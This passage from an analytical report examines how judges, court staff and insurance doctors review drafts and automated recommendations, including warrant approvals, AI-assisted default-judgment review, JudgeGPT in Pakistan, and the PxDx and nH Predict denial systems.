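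The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading". But a few extreme values can distort an ordinary correlation, and the data include an approval that took 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the file open. When the researchers controlled for other factors, 600 extra words added about a minute. The medians for different kinds of crime also rise with length:

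| Type of crime | Median length, in words | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mostly drunk driving | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The last column shows the median length divided by the median time. Judges who know the format and skim the familiar parts might read at these speeds, though the longer affidavits may also concern harder cases. Experience seems to matter too, since judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers approved requests more than two minutes faster than other judges, after controls. These former defence lawyers are unlikely to be the judges who care least about searches. A median of three minutes is therefore poor evidence that review is nominal, though approving long, detailed affidavits in under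 a minute is good evidence that it is.

### What judges and officials replied

Utah's judges and court officials have offered several innocent explanations for the short review times. Judge Todd Shaughnessy said in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges should prove they are really reading search warrants, critics say* (2019) that drunk-driving requests are simple. He added that officers sometimes file as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene that differ by only a sentence or two, and that he skips to the new part. Officials also said that a judge who has already refused a request needs little time to check the corrected version, according to the Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*.

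De Figueiredo and colleagues could test these explanations by leaving out the cases in question:

| Approvals included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drunk-driving cases | 3:11 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |
| Without near-copies of other affidavits | 2:38 |

De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for near-copies by comparing every approved affidavit with every other, using a score for shared wording that they explain in an appendix. They dropped any affidavit that scored 0.9 or more out of 1. The median review time fell, apparently because the near-copies tended to be long. Near-copies were also about as common among the one-minute approvals as among approvals in general. None of these explanations accounts for the short review times.

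Shaughnessy also said that an officer may phone the judge first, in which case the judge already knows the facts when the clock starts. The researchers could not rule this out from the timestamps, but they understood from judges that such contact was fairly rare. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out during a review. The researchers found no sign that this had restarted the clock, but they admit their data probably wouldn't show it.

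The Utah Judiciary has objected to the study as a whole. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccuracies almost a year before publication and that the authors had not made its suggested corrections. The statement doesn't identify the inaccuracies, so outsiders cannot judge how much they matter. The judiciary also said that, by its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

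That average is compatible with a three-minute median. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a judge leaves the tenth open for 93 minutes, the mean is 12 minutes and the median is three. The study's own mean was about nine minutes, even after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases.

The approval rate may also be high because someone screens the requests before a judge sees them. A prosecutor or police supervisor sometimes does this, but the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, notes that it is not required. If screening removes most weak requests, few that reach the judge should fail, and even a careful judge will refuse few. The researchers found no significant difference in approval time between affidavits that a lawyer had checked and the rest. They could not test whether screening explains the approval rate, because they did not know which requests should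 have failed.

Michael Drechsel, a state court administrator, said time was the wrong thing to measure. He said the important question was whether judges approve searches without probable cause, and that the courts had not seen this happen. He is right that the catch rate would be a better measure, but the courts were unlikely to notice bad approvals because so few people challenge warrants. Steven Burton of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers replied that a judge who doesn't read a request carefully can be right only by coincidence.

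De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for bad approvals by reading 231 approvals chosen at random and another 40 that had taken a minute or less. After officers found a stolen gun under a car seat, one judge let them take DNA from both people in the car, although the officers never explained in the affidavit why DNA was relevant. Another judge approved the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" in 39 seconds without any mention of whose it was.

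The researchers don't say how many of the approvals were bad, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their sample. Any count would also depend on the counter's standard for probable cause. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, the certainty they said they needed to find probable cause ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

The researchers warn that requiring a minimum review time might make officers wait longer without making judges read more. In 2019, the Libertas Institute and the defence lawyers proposed that judges mark or write down the passages that establish probable cause. This would at least require judges to find the relevant facts, although a hurried judge could still copy a passage without weighing the rest.

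### Default judgments in Los Angeles

For default judgments, researchers do have an independent assessment of which requests were defective. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

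Each year the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases. The researchers estimate that staff lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page.

Law students checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, spending about 14 minutes on each. Three students checked each case separately, and the majority view counted as correct. By that standard, 4 percent of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court should have reduced the amount in 10 percent of cases, and 32 percent needed a correction before judgment.

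For 92 of the cases, the researchers sampled requests rather than granted judgments, so the sample could have included refusals. The court refused none of the 92, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Six cases are too few to estimate the court's catch rate precisely, since a court that normally caught 40 percent of such defects would still miss six in a row about 5 percent of the time. The students' labels are also uncertain, because two students checking the same case disagreed 12 percent of the time on the hardest requirement.

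### What an AI assistant changed

Worledge and colleagues then ran an experiment with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, the students reviewed cases for up to ten minutes each. The researchers randomly gave some students an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and linked to the quotes or tables in the file that supported it.

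The comparison uses 204 reviews from each group. The researchers drew the cases from a set of 168 and gave some of them to several students.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with a major defect that students rejected | 73% (8 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |
| Filings without a major defect that students rejected | 18% | 9% |
| All filings rejected for a major defect | about 21% | about 13% |
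| Excessive claims that students spotted | 61% (11 of 18) | 94% (17 of 18) |

Even without the assistant, students rejected 73 percent of the filings with major defects, while the court had rejected none of the six in its own sample. But the students had up to ten minutes and an explicit checklist, and they knew they were in a study. Court staff averaged four minutes and had no standard checklist. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that newcomers could find most of the defects in the file without an opponent to point them out.

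The unassisted students also wrongly rejected 18 percent of the filings that had no major defect. Because most filings had no such defect, about four in five of their rejections were wrong. Approving all 204 filings would have produced 11 mistakes on this question, compared with about 38 by the unassisted students and 20 by the assisted ones.

Approving everything would therefore have produced the fewest mistakes, but the mistakes are not equally harmful. A debt buyer will notice a wrongful rejection and can object, while a defendant who never came to court may not learn of a wrongful judgment until their wages are garnished.

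With the assistant, students caught only one more of the 11 major defects, which could easily be chance. The clearer benefits were fewer wrongful rejections and about 26 percent less time spent on each requirement. Average accuracy per requirement was also 6 percent higher. The students' overturn rate fell from about 21 to 13 percent while their decisions improved, so someone who monitored only that rate could have mistaken the drop for growing deference to the machine.

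Students who used the assistant also showed some automation bias. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right. The session lasted four hours, and people who use such a tool for months may check it less. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

The assistant does part of an opposing lawyer's job by pointing the reviewer to the page that matters. But it works only from the papers the debt buyer filed. If the defendant has already paid and the file doesn't mention it, the reviewer can't find out, even with the assistant's help.

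## Judges who sign drafts written by others, including AI

Judges sign much text that they did not write. Law clerks draft opinions, magistrate judges write recommendations for district judges, and in many courts the winning side's lawyer prepares the order. AI tools now write some of this text too. Judges usually owe these drafts no legal deference, but the drafts may still influence them.

### Anchoring experiments with judges

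Researchers have mostly studied anchoring with numbers, because numbers are easy to compare. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave hypothetical cases to 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle parts of cases for district judges and try some civil cases themselves. In one case, the judges had to decide the compensation for an electrician who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him.

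Guthrie (2007) reports in *Misjudging* that 66 judges decided how much to award after reading only the facts of the case. Another 50 first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The motion had no merit, and all but two of the judges who ruled on it rejected it. They still awarded 29 percent less on average than the first group.

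The same researchers found similar effects in other cases, some of which they review in a later paper, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*

| What the judges had to value | Number that some of them saw | Award without the number | Award with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electrician's loss of the use of his legs | $75,000, in a meritless motion | $1,249,000 (mean) | $882,000 (mean) |
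| A teacher's loss of an arm | $10 million, demanded in settlement talks | $808,000 (mean) | $2,210,000 (mean) |
| Mental anguish after a discriminatory dismissal | $415,300, from a "court TV show" | $6,250 (median) | $50,000 (median) |

The rules of evidence forbid judges from using the settlement demand in the second case. In another study, bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a loan. The researchers reminded them that the Supreme Court had called the original rate irrelevant, but judges who saw an original rate of 21 percent still set a higher new rate than the other judges did.

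Rachlinski and colleagues concede that these numbers may have been informative, since a defendant who files a motion about a $75,000 minimum may be signalling that the case is worth little, and a high interest rate may indicate a risky borrower. A judge who used the number as a clue would have broken a rule in some of these cases, but would not necessarily have reasoned badly.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack removed this possibility in a German experiment published in 2006. Participants read about a crime and rolled two dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either three or nine. They said whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than the total, then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a three chose about five months on average, compared with about eight for those who rolled a nine. Rachlinski and colleagues point out that participants may not have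 taken the exercise seriously, because rolling dice is such a strange thing to ask of a judge.

Later work supports anchoring in general better than the size of the dice result. Rachlinski and colleagues ran four more studies and found, for example, that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. A meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues suggests that the strength of the effect may depend on several features of the situation. So we should not assume that the eight-fold difference in the television case is typical.

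Some evidence also comes from real sentencing in Maryland, where officials made mistakes on the forms that produce recommended sentences. A study that Rachlinski and colleagues cite found that the mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences judges gave. These judges were in a similar position to someone who reviews an AI's output, because they were free to reject a recommendation that was wrong.

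Anchoring can also make the overturn rate misleading. Suppose the correct sentence is 24 months, the form mistakenly recommends 36, and the judge gives 30. The records show that the judge changed the recommendation, but half of the error remains. For decisions about amounts, the catch rate therefore has to measure how much of an error the reviewer removes.

Reviewers may still be influenced by what they have seen even if they must explain their decisions or are told to ignore it. When the three researchers asked judges to explain their decisions, an irrelevant number influenced their awards as much as before. In an experiment that Guthrie describes, judges decided whether a film studio had promised a consultant a producer credit. Of 45 judges who heard only the ordinary evidence, 25 ruled for the consultant. Other judges also heard a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had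 never asked for the credit. Of the 24 who ruled that the recording was confidential and could not be used, only seven found for him.

The second comparison is not fully random because it leaves out the judges who would have allowed the recording. Judges also managed to disregard some kinds of evidence, including an inadmissible confession. Still, asking reviewers for their opinion before they see the draft is a safer way to get an independent one.

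### Prosecutors' drafts in Texas death-penalty cases

A prisoner sentenced to death in Texas can return to the trial court with new claims, for example that the defence lawyer was incompetent. If the facts are disputed, each side may submit proposed findings, a draft of what the judge should conclude. The judge can sign one of the drafts, edit it or write something else.

Jordan Steiker, James Marcus and Thea Posel of the University of Texas compared the prosecutors' drafts with the signed findings in 191 such cases from Harris County, which includes Houston. In a 2018 article, they reported that judges had adopted the prosecutors' findings word for word in 96 percent of the cases.

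This share, the verbatim adoption rate, limits how high the catch rate can be. A judge who corrects an error in a draft has to change the text, and judges changed it in only about eight of the 191 cases. If a fifth of the drafts, or 38, contained an error that mattered, the judges corrected at most about eight of them, or about 21 percent. In the overturn-rate formula, the catch rate, *d*, cannot be larger than the share of drafts changed divided by the error rate, *e*. This limit is useful only with an estimate of *e*, because if just 2 percent of the drafts were wrong, the judges could have caught every error.

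A judge may also have innocent reasons for signing a draft unchanged. In some courts, the judge decides first and then asks the winner to write up the decision. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the trial judge announced the result and the main reasons before asking the winning side's lawyer for a draft, then let the other side respond to it. The Supreme Court criticised copying findings from a party, but held that they are still the judge's own and that an appeals court may overturn them only for clear error. Lawyers may also have revised a draft at the judge's request before the judge signs it.

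Judges may have ruled for the prosecution so often because most of the prisoners' claims were weak, but that is a poor explanation for the identical wording. The drafts were long documents by one side's lawyers, who had good reason to describe the evidence in their own favour. A judge who had studied the record independently would normally want to change something, even while agreeing with the result.

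Other records could help tell these explanations apart. If the judge announced reasons at a hearing before the draft arrived, the draft may just record them. A long draft that the judge signed the day it arrived is more suspicious, and so is one whose factual errors reappear in the signed version. Edits don't prove careful review, since a judge can correct the spelling without checking the evidence.

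Signing a prosecutor's draft also affects later stages of the case, because if the prisoner goes to federal court, the judge there must presume that the state court's factual findings are correct. The usual reason for this deference is that a neutral judge has weighed the evidence. If the state judge only signed the draft, the federal judge is in effect deferring to the prosecutor. Similarly, when an employee approves an AI's report without checking it, colleagues may rely on the report because a person approved it.

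### Magistrate judges' recommendations

A magistrate judge's draft comes from a neutral official, so a district judge has better reasons to trust it than a draft from one of the parties. A district judge can ask a magistrate judge to write a "report and recommendation" on a motion that could end a case. The parties have 14 days to object. The district judge must decide de novo any part that a party objects to, and can accept, reject or change the recommendation.

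The share of recommendations that district judges adopt is hard to interpret because it combines contested and uncontested ones. Suppose a court receives 100 recommendations. Nobody objects to 70 of them, and the district judge adopts them all. The judge changes six of the 30 contested ones. The overall adoption rate is 94 percent, which makes the judge's review look like a formality, even though the judge changed a fifth of the contested recommendations.

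Even among contested recommendations, a high adoption rate could have several causes. District judges choose their court's magistrate judges on merit and see their work for years, so they may have good evidence that the recommendations are reliable. They may also be reluctant to embarrass a colleague, or too busy to redo the analysis. A court could test for undue deference by having district judges decide a random sample of contested motions before reading the recommendation, and comparing the results with those for contested motions where they read it first. By randomising what reviewers see, researchers have already found deference among analysts who work with AI agents.

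### Court orders with non-existent cases

In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because the trial judge had relied on cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, and the appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases. The wife noticed the problem and appealed. The lawyer's appeal brief cited more invented cases, and the court fined the lawyer $2,500.

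Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors in the same year. Both later acknowledged that staff had used AI tools to draft them, as the business news site PYMNTS reported. Both judges said the drafts went onto the public record before their offices had done the usual checks. If so, the two cases show that a court can issue a draft without effective review. They are weaker evidence about how many errors judges miss when they do read a draft.

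An invented case is much like a seeded error, except that nobody planted it. It is plainly wrong under any standard of review, and a judge or clerk can find it by looking up the citation. A judge who misses one has probably not checked the draft's legal support at all, though even a careful judge might miss a subtle misreading of a real case.

These incidents don't show what share of invented cases judges and their staff catch before signing, because no one knows how many they have removed or how many remain in orders that nobody appealed. Lawyers on the losing side also find invented cases more easily than they find bad reasoning, so the public examples probably overrepresent invented cases.

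### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the largest experiment with AI in courts, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes and passes the ten most relevant extracts to the model. The answer has footnotes that the judge can open to check the sources.

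The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country, into three groups. Every group took a six-lecture course.

| Group | Judges | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use the tool and check its answers | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
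| No JudgeGPT | 182 | Technology and law | – | – |

The last two columns compare each group with the judges who had no access. The targeted course clearly made judges use the tool more.

Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that a district court resolved 1,848 more cases a year when about 20 percent of its judges had received the tool and targeted training in the first round than it would have if none had. That is 6.3 percent of the average district's total.

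This result is less secure than the size of the trial suggests, because it comes from comparing districts with many first-round judges to districts with few, not from comparing the three groups. Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district, so the researchers could not see how many cases each judge resolved. Their figures run to the end of 2024, and the group without JudgeGPT did not begin its course until February 2025, so that group is not part of the estimate.

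Judges also volunteered for the programme, so districts with many first-round judges may already have had more enthusiastic judges or been trying to modernise. The researchers reply that the districts looked similar beforehand and that their earlier trends differed little.

The effect also seems too large for how much the judges used the tool. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, each would have resolved about 32 percent more cases. The average judge in the trial decided roughly 120 cases a month, so that is nearly 40 extra cases a month. Judges with targeted training sent a little more than 200 prompts each over their first 40 weeks, or about 22 a month, so they would have needed to resolve more than one extra case per prompt.

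A judge can reuse one good template in many cases, and a second group of judges in these districts started training in September 2024. These facts may explain part of the gap, but something other than JudgeGPT probably contributed to the increase.

### Whether fewer appeals means unchanged quality

Faster work could mean more mistakes, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to other judges in the same district courts. Losing parties filed about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. In districts with more JudgeGPT judges, this rate fell by less than 1 percent, and the fall is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. They conclude that resolving more cases did not seem to reduce quality.

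The appeal figures are evidence that judges did not begin issuing careless decisions that the losing side could easily recognise as wrong, because appeals should have risen if they had. But the appeal rate depends on both how many decisions are wrong and how many losing parties challenge them, and an AI tool could change both.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong and the losing side appeals 10 percent of those, or 10 decisions. Then suppose an AI drafting tool raises the number of wrong decisions to 120 but also makes the judgments more convincing, so that losers appeal only 8 percent of the wrong ones. Appeals of wrong decisions fall to 9.6, even though the number of errors has risen by a fifth.

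There is some evidence that the writing did change. The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted during the courses. Detection software classified about 8.5 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated in opinions by judges who had the tool and targeted training. A language model also compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, without being told which was which. It rated the later opinion better 59 percent of the time for judges with the tool and targeted training, and 42 percent for judges without the tool.

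Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of the comparisons and agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the estimated improvement is statistically weak, and a language model may favour text that another language model helped to write. A well-written opinion can also still reach the wrong result.

Reversal rates for these decisions in higher courts would be better evidence, but the researchers expect that data to take several years. A more direct test would be to have experienced judges decide a random sample of the cases afresh from the case files, without knowing whether the original judge had JudgeGPT.

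### How the judges used JudgeGPT

The researchers also had records of the judges' prompts. In nearly 60 percent of them, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had already settled on the conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, they asked the tool to do the central part of the job, such as assessing which decision was right or writing an opinion with little guidance.

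The judge still makes the decision with the first two kinds of prompt, but with the last kind, the AI drafts a decision and the judge reviews it. For a judge with targeted training, a fifth of all prompts would be about 40 requests, enough to matter if the judge accepted most of the answers.

The study does not report how often judges accepted the AI's drafts. A researcher with access to the prompts and the final judgments could compare the AI's drafts with what judges signed, as Steiker and colleagues did with the prosecutors' drafts, to see how much of each draft judges kept. However, judges who had described their own conclusions to the tool in detail would have good reason to keep its wording.

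Targeted training led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where they had been warned in training that it might invent an answer. Summaries and edited text are easier to check because the judge can compare them with the original.

### Highlights and summaries for law students

Some forms of AI help seem to make legal reading faster without replacing it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked them to find particular passages and judge the complaints' quality. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI-highlighted passages, some saw both, and some had no help.

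Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30 percent, with no loss on any of the quality measures. The summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those without help, but slower than those with highlighting alone. This may be because highlights help readers find the relevant text, while summaries give them more to read and check.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study that is closer to the review of AI drafts. Two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for mistakes. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the average check took 83 seconds instead of 148, and the reviewers said they trusted the summaries more.

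Faster checking and greater trust are good signs if reviewers still find the mistakes, but automation bias would also make reviewers faster and more trusting. Highlights based on the words the AI relied on could be especially risky when the AI has overlooked something, because they draw the reviewer's attention to the same parts of the document. Planting errors in unhighlighted passages would show whether reviewers miss them.

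### What US federal judges say about their own AI use

By judges' own account, AI-drafted orders still seem to be rare in US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent.

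Only 1.8 percent of the judges surveyed said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that the court files, according to the legal technology site LawNext. That is two of the about 110 who answered. The same share said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5 percent said they used it to "inform decisions".

These figures may be too low. More than three quarters of the judges in the sample did not respond, and a judge who lets AI draft opinions may not want to say so, even in a confidential survey. The survey also took place only months after the two federal orders were withdrawn. Only six appeals court judges answered, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts of appeals.

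Judges are also not always sure whether their staff use AI. One replied, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." About a fifth of judges formally prohibited AI in their offices, a third permitted it, and a quarter had no official policy. Another judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. The clerk could compare the AI's memo with their own research. A judge who receives only the AI's memo, under a clerk's name, has no such comparison and may not know to look for one.

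## Health insurance denials: quick sign-offs and rare appeals

Doctors who work for US health insurers also sign decisions that they did not prepare, and at some companies software does much of the preparation. An insurer may require approval before a treatment (prior authorization) or refuse to pay afterwards. In many states, a company doctor, called a medical director, must review a case before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Patients can appeal, but normally to the same insurer first.

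### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, adopted a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") more than a decade ago to handle bills for routine tests and treatments. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, described how it worked in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it accepts each one.
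2. When a bill arrives, software compares the procedure with the diagnosis.
3. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial.
4. A medical director signs the denials in batches, without opening the patients' records.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending even two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for those two months.

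Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing with statements from both sides, the company says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative.

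At the reading speed researchers used in their study of search warrants, a doctor could read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Even if the true average review time were ten times longer, the doctor could read only about 50 words, too few to consider a patient's circumstances.

A better defence is that the doctors didn't need to read each patient's records. If all 50 claims in a batch pair the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor can check the rule for denying them once and sign them all. But a doctor who does this cannot catch a mistake that only a patient's records would reveal.

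Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified.

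Cigna's estimates help explain why the doctors spent so little time. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor both review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Reviewing the nerve test claims this way would therefore have cost more than the denials saved. A company that uses AI for many small decisions could face the same problem, because careful review may cost more than each decision is worth.

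The published figures include denials but not the cases in which a doctor declined to sign one, so no one can calculate an override rate for PxDx from them, let alone a catch rate.

Several patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California and want to represent everyone whose claims it denied through PxDx. By May 2025, the court had dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, the judge found nothing in their insurance plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law.

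One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the other two plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx applies a fixed list, whereas nH Predict, built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, makes forecasts about individual patients who need nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the software compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the person should need. naviHealth staff, including medical directors, are involved in deciding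 when coverage ends.

Potter, a critic of the industry, reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the software's forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a stay forecast to last 20 days could vary by less than five hours. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff could extend one person's stay only by shortening someone else's. Either way, a reviewer with such a target has a personal reason not to override the software, even with full authority to do so.

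The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth overturned about 90 percent of such denials on appeal, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. News reports and social media posts have called the first figure a "90% error rate", but it covers only the denials that patients appealed.

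UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court has not yet ruled on that. The case now depends on the company's insurance documents, in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. If software in effect made the decisions, UnitedHealth may have broken its contracts.

The March 2026 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended coverage, and of how its internal AI board oversaw the software. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data.

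The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company brought in the new contractor and the new software together, the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone. It also does not measure how many of the extra denials were wrong. A more direct test of the software's influence would compare each forecast with the date coverage ended, much as researchers in Texas compared prosecutors' drafts with the findings judges signed.

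Under the timetable that Elkins (2026) set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add another defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

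### How often patients appeal and win

Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they can save money by refusing care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the most recent national figures. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 7.7 percent of requests (4.1 million). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

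Two reports from the HHS Office of Inspector General give figures for June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers decisions on admissions to skilled nursing facilities by 19 companies, which together insure about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). The companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers denials of admission to rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. Patients appealed about a third of those denials, according to Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

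| Prior authorization requests | Denials that patients appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities, June 2024 | about 33% | 43% | about 14% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | about 33% | 36% | about 12% |
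| Traditional Medicare, fiscal 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The last column is the share of denials appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded. Appeals about nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as those about rehabilitation facilities, yet they changed only a slightly larger share of all denials. Success rates also varied between insurers, from 14 to 86 percent for rehabilitation appeals.

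### Why 80 percent is not the error share

Of every 1,000 denials in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed about 115. Insurers changed 93 of those and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 93 to 978, depending on how many of the 885 were wrong.

An estimate based on appealed denials could be too high or too low. Doctors' offices have most reason to appeal when the patient's records are strong, so the 885 unappealed denials may include proportionally fewer mistakes. But many patients are too ill to appeal, and their denials could be as faulty as the ones insurers overturned. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that appealing may be especially hard for older people with cognitive decline (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

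The 80 percent figure is easily applied to denials it doesn't measure. According to ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote in a congressional letter to Cigna that if the Medicare Advantage figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's other insurance, PxDx was making people pay for care their plans should cover. But those figures concern requests for approval before treatment, while PxDx handles bills for treatment patients have already had. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so the appealed denials are probably selected differently too.

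New documents also make the 80 percent hard to interpret. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says insurers often overturn a denial because the doctor's office has sent information missing from the original request. Suppose this happened in 60 of the 93 successful appeals. The first reviewer would then have been wrong on the original file in only 33 of the 115 cases, or 29 percent. As with some disability claims, the other 60 denials would have been correct based on the file, but those patients still needed the care and had to wait for it.

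AHIP is right that the inspector general's nursing-facility figures don't separate these cases. But missing paperwork doesn't fully explain the differences in the table, because it would have to be far more common in requests for nursing facilities than for rehabilitation. Insurers may also fight harder over rehabilitation because it costs more.

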